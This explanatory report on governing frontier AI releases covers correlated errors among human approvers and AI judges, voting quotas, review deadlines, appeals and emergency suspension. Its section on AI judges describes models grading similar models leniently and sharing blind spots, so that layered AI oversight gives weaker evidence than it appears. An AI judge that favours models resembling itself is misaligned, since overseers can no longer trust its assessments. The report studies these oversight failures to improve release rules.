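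*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) studies AI models that judge other models' answers, and describes two reasons their votes may not be independent. Both also apply to human approvers. Several judges may respond to the same hidden factor, such as a flawed report that misleads them all. They may also pull each other towards agreement, which the paper represents with the Curie–Weiss model of magnetism. The paper proves that in both cases majority voting can make more errors than the best possible way of combining the votes. Finding that best way requires knowing how the judges' votes depend on one another, and a company rarely knows this about its own approvers.

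### When more checks make things worse

Engineers build in spare parts so that a machine keeps working when one of them fails, a practice called redundancy. Companies add approvers for much the same reason. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons:

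- Common-mode error: one fault can disable every component at once. An aeroplane with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine fire that brings it down. Every new guard might likewise be working for the attackers. In a release chain, each new approver with access to an unreleased model is another person who could leak it.
- Shirking: people take less care when they expect others to do the checking.
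- Overcompensation: people who feel protected take more risks. A development team might hand over a less finished model because three bodies are going to review it.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a case similar to a release review. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. One crash can't establish that, since nobody has counted the faults the same reviewers caught.

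How much shirking matters depends heavily on how much each extra guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead assumed that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The force then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. With a reduction of 5 per cent, it gets close to 100 per cent and stays there.

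Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right. He also gave reasons why each guard might be more effective in a larger force. A larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five. He read Sagan's article as a warning to think the numbers through, and noted that Sagan had not recommended against hiring more guards.

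*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three reasons on a computer. In the simulation, common-mode error made security fall as guards were added, and shirking made the drop larger. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it uses no data on real guards and can't show how strong the effects are.

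Shirking and shared mistakes are worse together, as the earlier calculation with three bodies shows. One careful body approves 20 per cent of unsafe models. If three bodies judge independently, the chain does worse than that single body only when each is careless enough to approve more than 58 per cent of unsafe models. If they share a judgement half the time, the chain does worse once each approves more than about 36 per cent.

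### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Approvers increasingly read evidence that an AI model has graded or summarised. A company might use several models from different developers as judges, expecting each to catch the others' errors. Researchers have tested this expectation on far more decisions than a release panel would make.

Language models often agree even when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Errors were more alike between models that shared a company or an architecture, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

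A standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means that their errors always coincide. The three bodies that share a judgement half the time have a correlation of 0.5, so they are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent bodies.

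*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than the best single judge, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, and the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

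Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while a unanimous verdict from nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the models' accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. At that level of correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones.

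Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8, which suggests that people disagree in more varied ways than models do. The comparison somewhat overstates how independently the humans judged, because a mistake that most of them shared would have been recorded as the correct answer.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their average correlation was 0.56, which makes three judges from three companies equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, slightly worse than the three invented bodies.

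Mixing models of different capability helped more than mixing models from different companies. Among the six leading models in the study, the correlation was about the same for two models from different companies (0.42) as for two from the same company (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one, which anyone can download, was 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90 to 91.5 per cent.

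But GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves, at 93.3 per cent. Less dependent judges help only if they are also good enough, so a company that added weak reviewers for variety could end up with worse decisions. Hossain and colleagues also found that if a small group of judges shares a blind spot, majority decisions can become less reliable even as average correlation falls. The average is therefore worth calculating, but only alongside other checks.

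A legal test had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the majority vote often missed the correct answer because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. A company would need an answer key to know in advance which model was best.

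A judge also needs to be independent of the model under review. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. A developer that uses its current model to grade the next one should expect some leniency, and using a competitor's model may not remove it.

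These experiments give little reason to expect three AI-written assessments to be three independent opinions. They used questions with known answers, and none tested a decision to release a model, so the exact numbers won't apply there.

### Causes of shared judgement and how to check for them

Six causes account for most of the dependence an analyst is likely to find in a release chain.

- Shared test reports. If one team writes the evidence for every stage, a mistake in it reaches everyone. The check is to trace each approver's evidence to whoever produced it and count the sources instead of the readers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its leadership may be separate bodies, but if both rely on the same Capabilities Report, they share its errors.
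- A common employer. Colleagues share assumptions, deadlines and an interest in the company's success. The check is to find out whether any approver can report to the board, or to someone outside, without going through management. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recommend considering auditors who report directly to the board. They note that an in-house team raises more doubts about independence than an outside firm, but an outside firm means showing sensitive information to more people. Embedded evaluators would have a different employer but work among the people they assess.
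- Appointment. Someone who chooses all the reviewers may choose people who think alike. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, show that the quality of appointees varies more over time when appointment is more centralised, because one good or bad appointer affects everyone. The check is to compare the votes of people appointed by the chief executive with those of people who were not, and to see whether dissenters get reappointed.
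- Pay. Reviewers who own shares may all gain from an early release, and an outside evaluator may hope for another contract. The check is to write down what each approver would gain or lose if the model came out this month, next year or never.
- Seeing earlier votes. An approver who knows that others have said yes has a reason to relax. The check is to have everyone record a provisional vote and reasons before seeing anyone else's, then count how many change their minds and in which direction.
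- The same AI tools. Reviewers who work separately may still ask the same model to search the same logs. The check is to list the tools behind each assessment and test them on examples with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues did with their judges.

An approver that sees earlier votes can stop acting as a check even when every approver behaves reasonably. In the example of the three bodies, with one model in ten unsafe, the third body concludes from its own review that it should refuse. That review alone would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 47 per cent. But the third body knows that the other two have approved. If it believes that they judged independently, it lowers its estimate to 4 per cent, and if it tolerates a 5 per cent risk, it approves despite its own review. If the second body had copied the first, the true chance would be 16 per cent.

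#### Measuring dependence from decisions

Voting records can show how alike two approvers are, but raw agreement is misleading because two good approvers will usually agree just by being right. Goel and colleagues start from a measure that corrects for this. With yes-or-no decisions, two approvers agree about a model's safety when both are right or both are wrong. If *o* is how often they agree and *e* is how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy, their similarity is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

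For example, two reviewers who are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. If they actually agree in 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. This is the same similarity as for the bodies that share a judgement half the time, even though the reviewers agree only nine percentage points more often than chance.

Companies have too few releases to measure reliably how independently approvers judge. With 20 past decisions, an estimated correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.4. Also, no one knows whether withholding a model was the right decision if the company never released it, and some faults in released models take months to appear.

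Planted cases would give better data. Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already run to learn about guards, and having people outside the guard force design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking. A company could similarly give its approvers test reports with deliberate flaws and see which flaws they catch and whether they all miss the same ones. Approvers who know a case is a test will probably read it more carefully than usual, so the company would have to mix planted reports with real ones. It would also have to reveal which reports were planted before anyone acted on the result.

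## Writing the release rules

Even careful, independent approvers make no difference if a model never reaches them, or if the company can release it when they run out of time. Anyone writing release rules, for a company or a government, faces the choices below. Each option prevents one kind of failure but makes another more likely, so the rules also need a way to detect when an option has stopped working.

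### Which releases the rules cover

The most common trigger is the computing power used in training, because a developer knows the figure before training starts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

De Mooy would use computing power only as a first screen, because a computing-power threshold misses changes made after the main training run. She would add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for later changes, and questions about how many people the release will reach and whether it includes the weights. She also argues that a government can publish its triggers without revealing its methods. Export-control rules gave exact thresholds for encryption for decades while the government's assessment methods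 stayed classified.

A capability trigger tracks the danger more closely, but it depends on definitions that people can apply. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for a US federal law. Khan (2026) points out in her annotated edition that several of its provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. She adds that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies publish hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories.

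The rules could also cover companies instead of models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers this because developers update their models almost weekly and any fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models. Under his approach, calling a model internal doesn't exempt it.

A company can't hold a full vote on every weekly fix, so even company-wide rules need to list which decisions require approval. The safest rules require approval by default, list the exemptions, and have someone outside the product team grant them. If the share of releases that go out under an exemption keeps rising, the exemptions are probably too broad.

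### Who appoints the approvers and pays them

A chief executive who appoints every reviewer can fill the posts quickly and probably knows who has the expertise. But the reviewers then owe their positions to the person whose plans they may have to refuse. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that a special committee could choose the first members and the board could then choose new ones. This would keep the company from gradually changing the board's direction through new appointments, but the board may keep choosing people who think alike.

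A company can also split the appointments. If the chief executive appoints two of five reviewers and the board committee appoints three, the chief executive's appointees can't approve a model without at least one of the others.

How board members can be dismissed matters as much as how they are appointed. Schuett and colleagues would allow dismissal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of how a member decided a case. Resignations can show that an arrangement has failed. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon resigned in 2022 after the company, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

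Payment gives a company another way to influence approvers. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds the trust behind it several years in advance, which makes it harder for Meta to use money as leverage. A draft bill from Anthropic would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to a Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The hope of another contract could still influence an evaluator paid on those terms. The standard remedies Khan names are rotating the auditors and having someone other than the company select them.

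### What evidence approvers get directly

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, delay it, or bury the important part in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. The rules should therefore let approvers see the original test results, talk to the people who ran the tests, and order further tests.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would go further and station independent examiners inside the companies, as the Pentagon does in its contractors' factories. The argument against this is that it increases the risk of leaks, which a company can reduce by letting approvers read the evidence on its own premises.

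The release rules should also cover redactions. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer writes the public report and decides what to remove from it. Khan suggests filing the full version confidentially with a regulator, which could check what was removed. If approvers' written reasons contain nothing beyond the management summary, the approvers either aren't getting the evidence or aren't reading it.

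### Two designs for the quota

Suppose a company wants four parties to vote on each release: the chief executive, the reviewers' panel, the board committee and an outside evaluator. One design requires approval from all four, and the other requires it from the chief executive and any two of the remaining three.

Under the second design, releasing a model requires the chief executive and at least two of the three bodies, so four different groups can release one. Two of those groups could not do so without a given body, so each body's power to prevent is 1/2. If every participant must approve, each has a veto.

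The error rates in the table were calculated earlier for three bodies that each independently approve 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. The chief executive signs whatever the bodies pass.

| | All must approve | Chief executive and any two bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Each body's power to prevent | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chief executive's power to prevent | 1 | 1 |
| Each body's power to initiate | 1/15 | 1/6 |
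| Chief executive's power to initiate | 1/15 | 1/3 |
| Unsafe models released | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Safe models held back | 27.1% | 2.8% |

With one unsafe model in ten, the break-even point is again about 23 needless delays for each harmful release. The figure falls to about 2.5 if half the models that reach the vote are unsafe, and rises to about 250 if only one in a hundred is. Good testing early in development means fewer unsafe models reach the vote, which weakens the case for a strict quota.

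A careful chief executive also weakens the case for the stricter rule. If the chief executive judges independently and as accurately as each body, the looser rule releases only 2.1 per cent of unsafe models, against 0.2 per cent under the stricter one. The stricter rule is then justified only if a harmful release is at least about 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If the chief executive signs everything, that threshold is 23, whether or not the bodies share judgements. When they share a judgement on half of all models, the stricter rule stops half as many extra unsafe models as it would if they judged independently, but it also holds back half as many extra safe ones, so the threshold stays the same.

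The harm done by wrongly refusing or wrongly approving a model varies from one release to the next. Refusing a safe model usually delays its sale and use by some weeks, because the company can submit it again. A harmful release may last only until someone switches the model off, unless the company has published the weights. A sensible policy could therefore require approval from all three bodies for publishing weights or for releasing a model that crosses a new danger threshold, and from two of the three for ordinary updates.

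The rules must also specify whether a majority means a majority of all members or only of those present, because low attendance can let a few people decide. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quota can bias a board towards inaction. The drafter may want that bias before a release but not after one, so the quota for releases shouldn't automatically apply to withdrawals.

The company can tell from later events whether the quota is wrong. If models that one body refused keep passing a second review unchanged, the quota is probably delaying releases without protecting anyone. If two bodies keep outvoting the third and the faults it predicted then appear in public, the quota is too low or the other two aren't listening.

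### Permitted outcomes

An approver who would accept a release to hospitals but not to everyone has no good option in a yes-or-no vote. De Mooy's answer, written for government reviews, is a closed list of five outcomes:

- proceed;
- proceed with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length while more evidence comes in;
- restriction under a named legal authority.

Each decision would come with written reasons tied to published standards. A closed list of possible decisions would rule out informal requests like the one that held up GPT-5.6.

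Votes are harder to count when there are more than two possible outcomes. If one body votes to proceed, one for limited deployment and one for a delay, no outcome has a majority. One solution is to rank the outcomes from most permissive to most restrictive and choose the most permissive one that enough bodies would accept. If two approvals are enough, the result is limited deployment, which two of the three bodies would accept. If all three must agree, the result is a delay. Each body still either accepts or rejects each outcome, so the measures of voting power still apply.

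In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) adds that a decision to block a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. He would also give access first to defenders of critical infrastructure.

Conditional approval is the outcome most open to abuse, because it lets approvers avoid saying no. Each condition needs a person responsible for it and a date on which approval lapses if the company hasn't met it. "Limited deployment" needs a maximum number of users. If most releases go out with conditions and nobody can say which conditions the company has met, conditional approval has become the same as unconditional approval.

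### The deadline

Suppose a body finishes only 60 per cent of its reviews on time, and in those it approves 20 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones. It then passes 0.6 × 20 = 12 per cent of all unsafe models and 0.6 × 90 = 54 per cent of all safe ones. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the other 40 per cent also pass, safe or unsafe, and the totals rise to 52 and 94 per cent.

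The rules could also allow one extension. The table assumes that the body then finishes 60 per cent of the remaining cases.

| If the body misses the deadline | Unsafe models passed | Safe models passed |
|---|---|---|
| silence means yes | 52% | 94% |
| one extension, then silence means yes | 33% | 92% |
| one extension, then silence means no | 17% | 76% |
| silence means no | 12% | 54% |

Changing the default after a missed deadline from yes to no stops an extra 40 per cent of unsafe models and 40 per cent of safe ones, because reviews of both are assumed to be equally likely to run late. If one model in ten is unsafe, the change is worthwhile when a harmful release is more than nine times as bad as a needless delay. In practice, unsafe models may take longer to assess. If the body finishes 70 per cent of reviews of safe models on time but only 30 per cent of reviews of unsafe ones, the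 threshold drops to about four times.

The effect grows when several bodies must approve a release. If three such bodies must all approve and each misses deadlines independently of the others, treating a missed deadline as approval lets through 14 per cent of unsafe models, compared with 0.8 per cent if all three always finished. Treating it as a rejection stops nearly all unsafe models but passes only 16 per cent of safe ones. No company would keep that rule for long, so when several bodies are slow, adding staff is a higher priority than changing the default.

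De Mooy would have a model released when the time for government review runs out. She argues that officials could otherwise hold it indefinitely without explaining why. To keep restricting it, they would have to cite a legal power and state their grounds.

OpenAI's proposal has the same default. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI didn't finish in time. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

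De Mooy worries about officials who don't want to decide, and Khan about those who can't keep up. Allowing one extension, with written reasons, partly addresses both concerns. In the table, it removes over a third of the unsafe passes and few of the safe ones. For the most dangerous category of release, a missing decision should still count as a refusal once the extension ends. A company that can't release a model until the review ends also has a reason to deliver its evidence early and pay for enough reviewers, whereas it would gain by delivering late if a missing decision counted as approval.

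The release rules need to define when the approver's review period begins. De Mooy points out that Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days but leaves the starting point undefined. The period could start when the approver has a complete set of evidence, with a few days at the beginning for the approver to make a single list of anything missing. The main number to track is the share of releases that go ahead because the deadline expired, since the approver in effect had no say in them.

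### Appeals and dissent

De Mooy wants a developer facing a restriction to receive a written explanation, a defined way to get it lifted and an appeal to a different authority. The case for this is strong when a government makes the decision, because an official who must persuade a second official needs reasons. Inside a company, an appeal can weaken the protection the first decision gave. If the first body approves 20 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones, and the company appeals every refusal to an equally accurate, independent second body, the share approved rises to 36 per cent of unsafe models and 99 per cent of safe ones.

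The rules can limit this by allowing appeals only on new evidence or a mistake in procedure. They can also let a dissenting reviewer appeal an approval, so that appeals aren't only a way to get a release approved. Schuett and colleagues mention another option, which is to let a company's directors override its ethics board only with the same majority that the ethics board had. The directors would then have to be unanimous to reverse a unanimous refusal. If nearly every appeal succeeds, the first body's decisions are only advice in practice.

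Recording dissent takes little effort. Anyone who votes against a release writes down what they expect to go wrong, and the note goes unedited to the board committee before the launch. The directors then learn who objected without depending on the chief executive to tell them. OpenAI's directors apparently did depend on the chief executive for this with the Deployment Safety Board. Over time, the notes also provide the evidence needed to test whether approvers judge independently.

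The argument against keeping the notes is that lawyers may obtain them after an accident, which could make reviewers write cautiously or avoid voting no. After a year without dissent, it is worth asking reviewers privately whether they held back objections, though every model may have been safe.

### Stopping a model that is already out

Approving a release and stopping one should require different numbers of bodies to agree. Suppose three bodies each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a serious fault in time, independently of one another. The chance of a suspension is 94 per cent if any one of them can suspend the model, and 22 per cent if all three must agree. But letting any one body suspend the model also makes false suspensions more likely. If each body independently raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of months, a sound model will be suspended in about 14 per cent of months.

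Keeping suspensions short limits that downside. Any one body could suspend the model for 72 hours, after which the suspension would end unless a second body agreed to continue it. A body that keeps renewing its own suspensions without persuading another body is using an emergency power as a veto.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that House members introduced in July 2026, private verifiers who find an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Anthropic's draft bill has the same 72-hour rule, but Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to order the suspension. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

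Anthropic's version requires two decisions to suspend a model, while the FRONTIER Act requires one. The extra decision makes a wrongful suspension less likely but delays a justified one. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A law could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's order for anything longer. Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. Tam (2026) writes in *United States* that none of the federal proposals for mandatory audits, evaluations before release and powers of suspension had become law.

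### Fresh approval after changes

Approval applies to the version the approvers saw. OpenAI's proposal calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, but doesn't set them. Reasonable triggers include a higher score on a test of dangerous capabilities, weaker safeguards, new tools or permissions, a new group of users, and publication of the weights.

Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a new review if the company compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a review is required only when a test score rises by more than 5 per cent, and each update raises the score by 2 per cent. Ten updates would raise it by 22 per cent without a review. If the company instead compares each version with the last *approved* one, the third update triggers a review. If a model has gone through many updates since its last vote, the company may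 be using the wrong comparison.

### How the published proposals measure up

The table compares the proposals on the two choices that most affect who decides.

| Proposal | Who can refuse a release | If no decision comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| De Mooy's standards | the government, under a named legal power | the release goes ahead |
| Sexton's mandatory vetting | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | no rule given |
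| OpenAI's proposal, annotated by Khan | nobody outside the company | the release goes ahead |
| Ball's private oversight | nobody, but a developer can lose legal protection | the release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | a federal judge, at Commerce's request | the release goes ahead |
| Ethics board in Schuett and colleagues | the ethics board, if a contract makes its decisions binding | depends on the contract |

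OpenAI's proposal makes testing compulsory but leaves the release decision with the developer, which would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. In voting terms, CAISI would be a dummy, meaning its vote could never change the outcome. Khan considers this arrangement workable for most risks. It is weakest for catastrophic ones, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit undoes the harm.

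Sexton's proposal is the only one here that requires someone to decide, before every covered release, whether the model is safe enough. He criticises the FRONTIER Act because it never requires anyone to make that judgement. He says less about how long the decision can take, and critics of government review fear a veto without a deadline most. He also notes that CAISI's budget is $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year.

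Ball's system is voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer that met one body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete, which might produce better methods but could also reward the most lenient. As a safeguard, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company that body had certified would then lose its protection. Companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body. But the more companies a body certified, the more disruptive it would be to revoke its licence, so the commission might hesitate.

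An ethics board can make binding decisions if it is a separate legal entity with a contract. Schuett and colleagues note that even then, the board can't force the company to obey. The company would only be liable for breaking the contract, so the penalty has to be large compared with the revenue from an early release.

#### Internal audit

Internal auditors can check whether everyone who should have voted on a release did, but they can't refuse the release. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance, including release gates and the controls on overriding them. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest because decision rules change less often than models. But these audits can miss failures in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and procedures but left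 a known vulnerability unpatched.

Audits are too slow to be an approval step. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a review that began on launch day could end halfway to the next launch. Auditors are more useful for checking a sample of past releases each year, comparing the date of every required vote with the launch date, and for investigating immediately when a model goes out without a required approval.

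Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and controls what they see. This protects secrets but can leave outsiders with little evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive material directly. If the same finding appears year after year, the audit function has stopped working.

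### Objections to stricter rules

#### Delay

Developers release frontier models every few months, but the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision, as Sexton concedes. Ball argues that every month matters in the competition with China. Deadlines and exemptions for small updates reduce the delay, and reviewers who work alongside developers during training have less to do at the end. Whether the remaining delay is justified depends on the ratio of harm to delay, and for a model with ordinary capabilities it often won't be.

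#### State power

A government with the power to refuse dangerous models can also use it against companies it dislikes. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) argues that the US executive can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without publishing its reasons, and that a future administration might use such powers against a company it considers "too woke".

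Sexton shares the concern about politicised decisions but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the government already has a standing veto in practice, so a statute would replace improvised decisions with predictable ones. Anthropic's draft shows how a statute could limit that power, with a short list of risks, a judge, and a ban on suspensions by any other department. Sexton's argument holds only if the statute also stops Commerce from restricting models through export-control letters. Otherwise, officials who expected to lose in court could easily use a letter instead.

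#### Competition

Large companies can afford audits and lawyers that a new rival can't. When Anthropic's chief executive called for the government to have the power to block releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting to lock in its own dominance. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer. Secrecy adds to the large companies' advantage. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says that the companies that have read the White House's review rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

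Publishing the rules would remove that advantage at almost no cost. Public funding would help pay for the tests. Anthropic's size threshold exempts small companies, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. Charging small developers less for the same review would be safer than exempting them.

### Checklist for drafting release rules

| Choice | What the rules should settle | Sign that it is failing |
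|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which releases and internal uses need approval, and who grants exemptions | A growing share of releases is exempt |
| Appointment | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss each approver, and for what reasons | Approvers resign in protest, or lose their posts after voting no |
| Evidence | Access to original results and testers, and the right to order more tests | Written reasons only repeat management's summary |
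| Quota | Votes needed, whether absent members count, and how to treat ties | Refused models later pass unchanged, or a dissenting body keeps being right |
| Outcomes | A closed list, with an owner and expiry date for each condition | Most approvals are conditional and nobody checks the conditions |
| Deadline | When the clock starts, how many extensions there are, and what silence means | Models go out because time ran out |
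| Appeal | Who can appeal, in which direction, on what grounds and to whom | Nearly every appeal succeeds |
| Dissent | Written objections that reach the directors before launch | Nobody has dissented in a year |
| Emergency stop | Who can suspend a model alone, for how long, and who can extend it | One body keeps renewing suspensions alone |
| Fresh approval | Which changes need a new vote, compared with the last approved version | Many updates have gone out since the last vote |
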